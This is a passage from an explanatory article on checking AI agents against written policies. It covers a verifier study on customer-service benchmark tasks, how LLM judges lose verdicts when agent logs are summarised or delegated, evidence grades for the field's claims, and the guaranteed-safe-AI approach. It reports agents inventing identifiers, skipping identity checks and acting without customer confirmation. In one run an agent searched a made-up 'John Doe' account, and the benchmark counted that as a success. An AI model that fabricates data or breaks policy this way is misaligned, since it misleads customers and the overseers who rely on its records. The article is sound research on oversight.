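An agent that never pays anyone would comply fully with M1, so the shop also needs to know how many customers still get their refunds. In the most cited evidence on this, Dantas and colleagues report that a verifier stopped 94 per cent of the unsafe actions in one study. In most settings, however, the agents finished under 5 per cent of their tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. They attribute this low rate to agents switching to other unsafe routes.

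The numbers come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer service benchmark that Bhat and colleagues used. In one version, the agent worked alone. In another, the same model also planned each step and checked each action against the written policy. A third version used a verifier without access to the policy. Across all three versions, there were 2,970 runs. A script then checked the runs for violations such as skipping the identity check, acting without the customer's confirmation or inventing an identifier.

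| Setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Without a verifier, the models almost never completed a task safely. Adding one raised the rate of safe completion slightly in three settings and left it unchanged in the fourth. The study therefore doesn't support the wording Dantas and colleagues use when they grade this finding, that blocking unsafe actions reduces safe completion.

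The explanation about other unsafe routes is also doubtful. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail were invented identifiers, which it also produced without a verifier. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give his details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search found an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

The claim that 94 per cent of violations were blocked is also hard to interpret. It applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where 93.7 per cent of runs contained an invented identifier. Even if every run without a verifier contained one, more than 600 runs with a verifier must have too. If the verifier blocked 94 per cent of violations, it would have blocked about 16 calls for each one that got through, or around 10,000 in total. But the whole study recorded only about 2,400 occasions on which a verifier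 rejected a call, nearly all of them single rejections. Either the script also counted calls that the verifier had blocked, or the 94 per cent covers a narrower set of violations.

In the study, planning and checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. Rejections themselves reduced task completion less than one might expect. Runs in which the verifier rejected something but no tool call failed succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for runs with neither rejections nor failed tool calls.

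Better checks can improve results substantially. Bhat and colleagues' code-based checkers more than doubled an agent's score on the telecom tasks of the newer benchmark, and Agent-C raised both compliance and task completion. Sah and colleagues recommend having code confirm that every identifier comes from an earlier tool result, as the in-car system does. A language model is badly suited to this check because it has to compare long strings across a long conversation.

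### What happens when the verifier sees a summary

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. If the refund agent delegates a case and gets back only "Refund handled", its log shows neither the amount nor the approval. Systems also often shorten long logs to save space, which can remove similar details.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how this affects LLM judges. They took about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks and showed the judges the same run in different forms. Seven language models acted as judges, each with four different procedures. Among the verdicts that were correct with the full record, judges lost

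- 31.0 per cent when a single larger action replaced several steps,
- 30.9 per cent when the steps happened inside a delegated task, and
- 20.3 per cent when a short marker replaced the earlier history.

"Lost" means that the judge gave either a wrong verdict or none at all, and the difference matters a great deal for safety. The table shows the results for three of the procedures when a larger action replaced several steps:

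| Procedure | Correct verdicts lost | Now wrong | Now missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers directly | 16.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Judge must first identify its evidence | 34.5% | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Judge identifies evidence, then audits its verdict | 49.3% | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct judge looks most reliable in the first column, but it gives the most wrong verdicts. If the evidence is no longer in the record, "undecided" is the right answer, and the other two procedures gave it far more often. (The comparison is only approximate, because each procedure started with a different set of correct verdicts.)

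Putting the missing steps back recovered 85.5 per cent of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test, asking the judges again with the same shortened record recovered 23 to 33 per cent, so some of the losses probably reflect inconsistent judges more than missing evidence. Restoring the names and order of the actions, but not their arguments or results, recovered 34 to 54 per cent. A delegated agent at the shop should therefore return its full log, including amounts and approvals, rather than just a list of the tools it used.

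Even with the full record, the judges' balanced accuracy was mostly between 51 and 66 per cent on ATBench, a benchmark about whether an agent's run was safe. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Sheshanarayana and Goli measure only whether correct verdicts stay correct, so a judge could do well on their test and still be wrong about most runs.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system from medical research. Its four levels run from "High" (the reported figure is probably close to the true one) to "Very Low" (it is probably far off). Two claims got "Moderate" and seven got "Very Low".

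| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 cases | Moderate |
| Over 90% of translations into temporal logic are well-formed | at least four studies | Moderate |
| Run-time enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains | Agent-C and AgentSpec | Very Low |
| Checking a workflow graph finds defects in under a second | AgentProof, 18 workflows | Very Low |
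| Enforcement reduces safe completion | Sah and colleagues | Very Low |

The two better-supported claims provide little evidence about whether verification works. One is about agents tested in 2024, and the other is about whether formulas are well-formed, not whether they mean the right thing. Most claims about enforcement got the lowest grade because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

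Even these grades are somewhat generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", but Dantas and colleagues started at "High" on the grounds that benchmark tests are more controlled. They advise readers who prefer the stricter rule to lower every grade by one level. The survey also has gaps. One person did the original screening, and a later check found ten relevant papers that the search had missed. Fifteen of the 38 studies it covers are preprints.

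### Guaranteed safe AI

All the checks so far concern what the shop's software does or records. Suppose the agent sends a payment of 150 euros, the connection drops, and the agent sends the payment again. The bank may carry out both. If the shop's log shows one failed payment and one successful one, M1 appears to hold, although the customer has received 300 euros without approval. A verifier needs a model of how banks behave to catch this in advance.

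*Guaranteed safe AI*, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the refund agent, the world model could include the rule that a payment without confirmation may have gone through. The verifier would then find the double-payment error before any customer was paid twice.

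The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for open settings. A proof that the agent never misleads a customer would need a model of what each customer already knows, how they read a sentence, and what they will conclude from it. If the model is wrong, the proof can be valid and the agent can still mislead the customer. Tests on past conversations would give only the model's average accuracy, as with the score for misleading replies.

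Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to make exact predictions. It can allow for a set of possible outcomes or a range of probabilities, as long as these include what really happens. Over-estimates in abstract interpretation use the same idea. Supporters also argue that every safety case relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so others can criticise them.

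This is a good answer for the bank, since "the payment may have gone through" is easy to write down and covers both possibilities. It doesn't help much with M3. If the model allows customers to draw any conclusion from any reply, even a full and accurate answer might mislead somebody, so the verifier always returns "undecided". A narrower model would need evidence about how people understand such replies, including cases where careful readers disagree. In practice, the approach therefore works best if developers restrict an AI system to tasks whose effects people can already model.

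Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. ARIA originally planned to develop mathematical tools for writing and checking world models, train specialised AI systems to use the tools, and test the results in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025, it dropped the plan for specialised AI systems and shifted its focus to the tools, because it expected general-purpose models to become able to use them.
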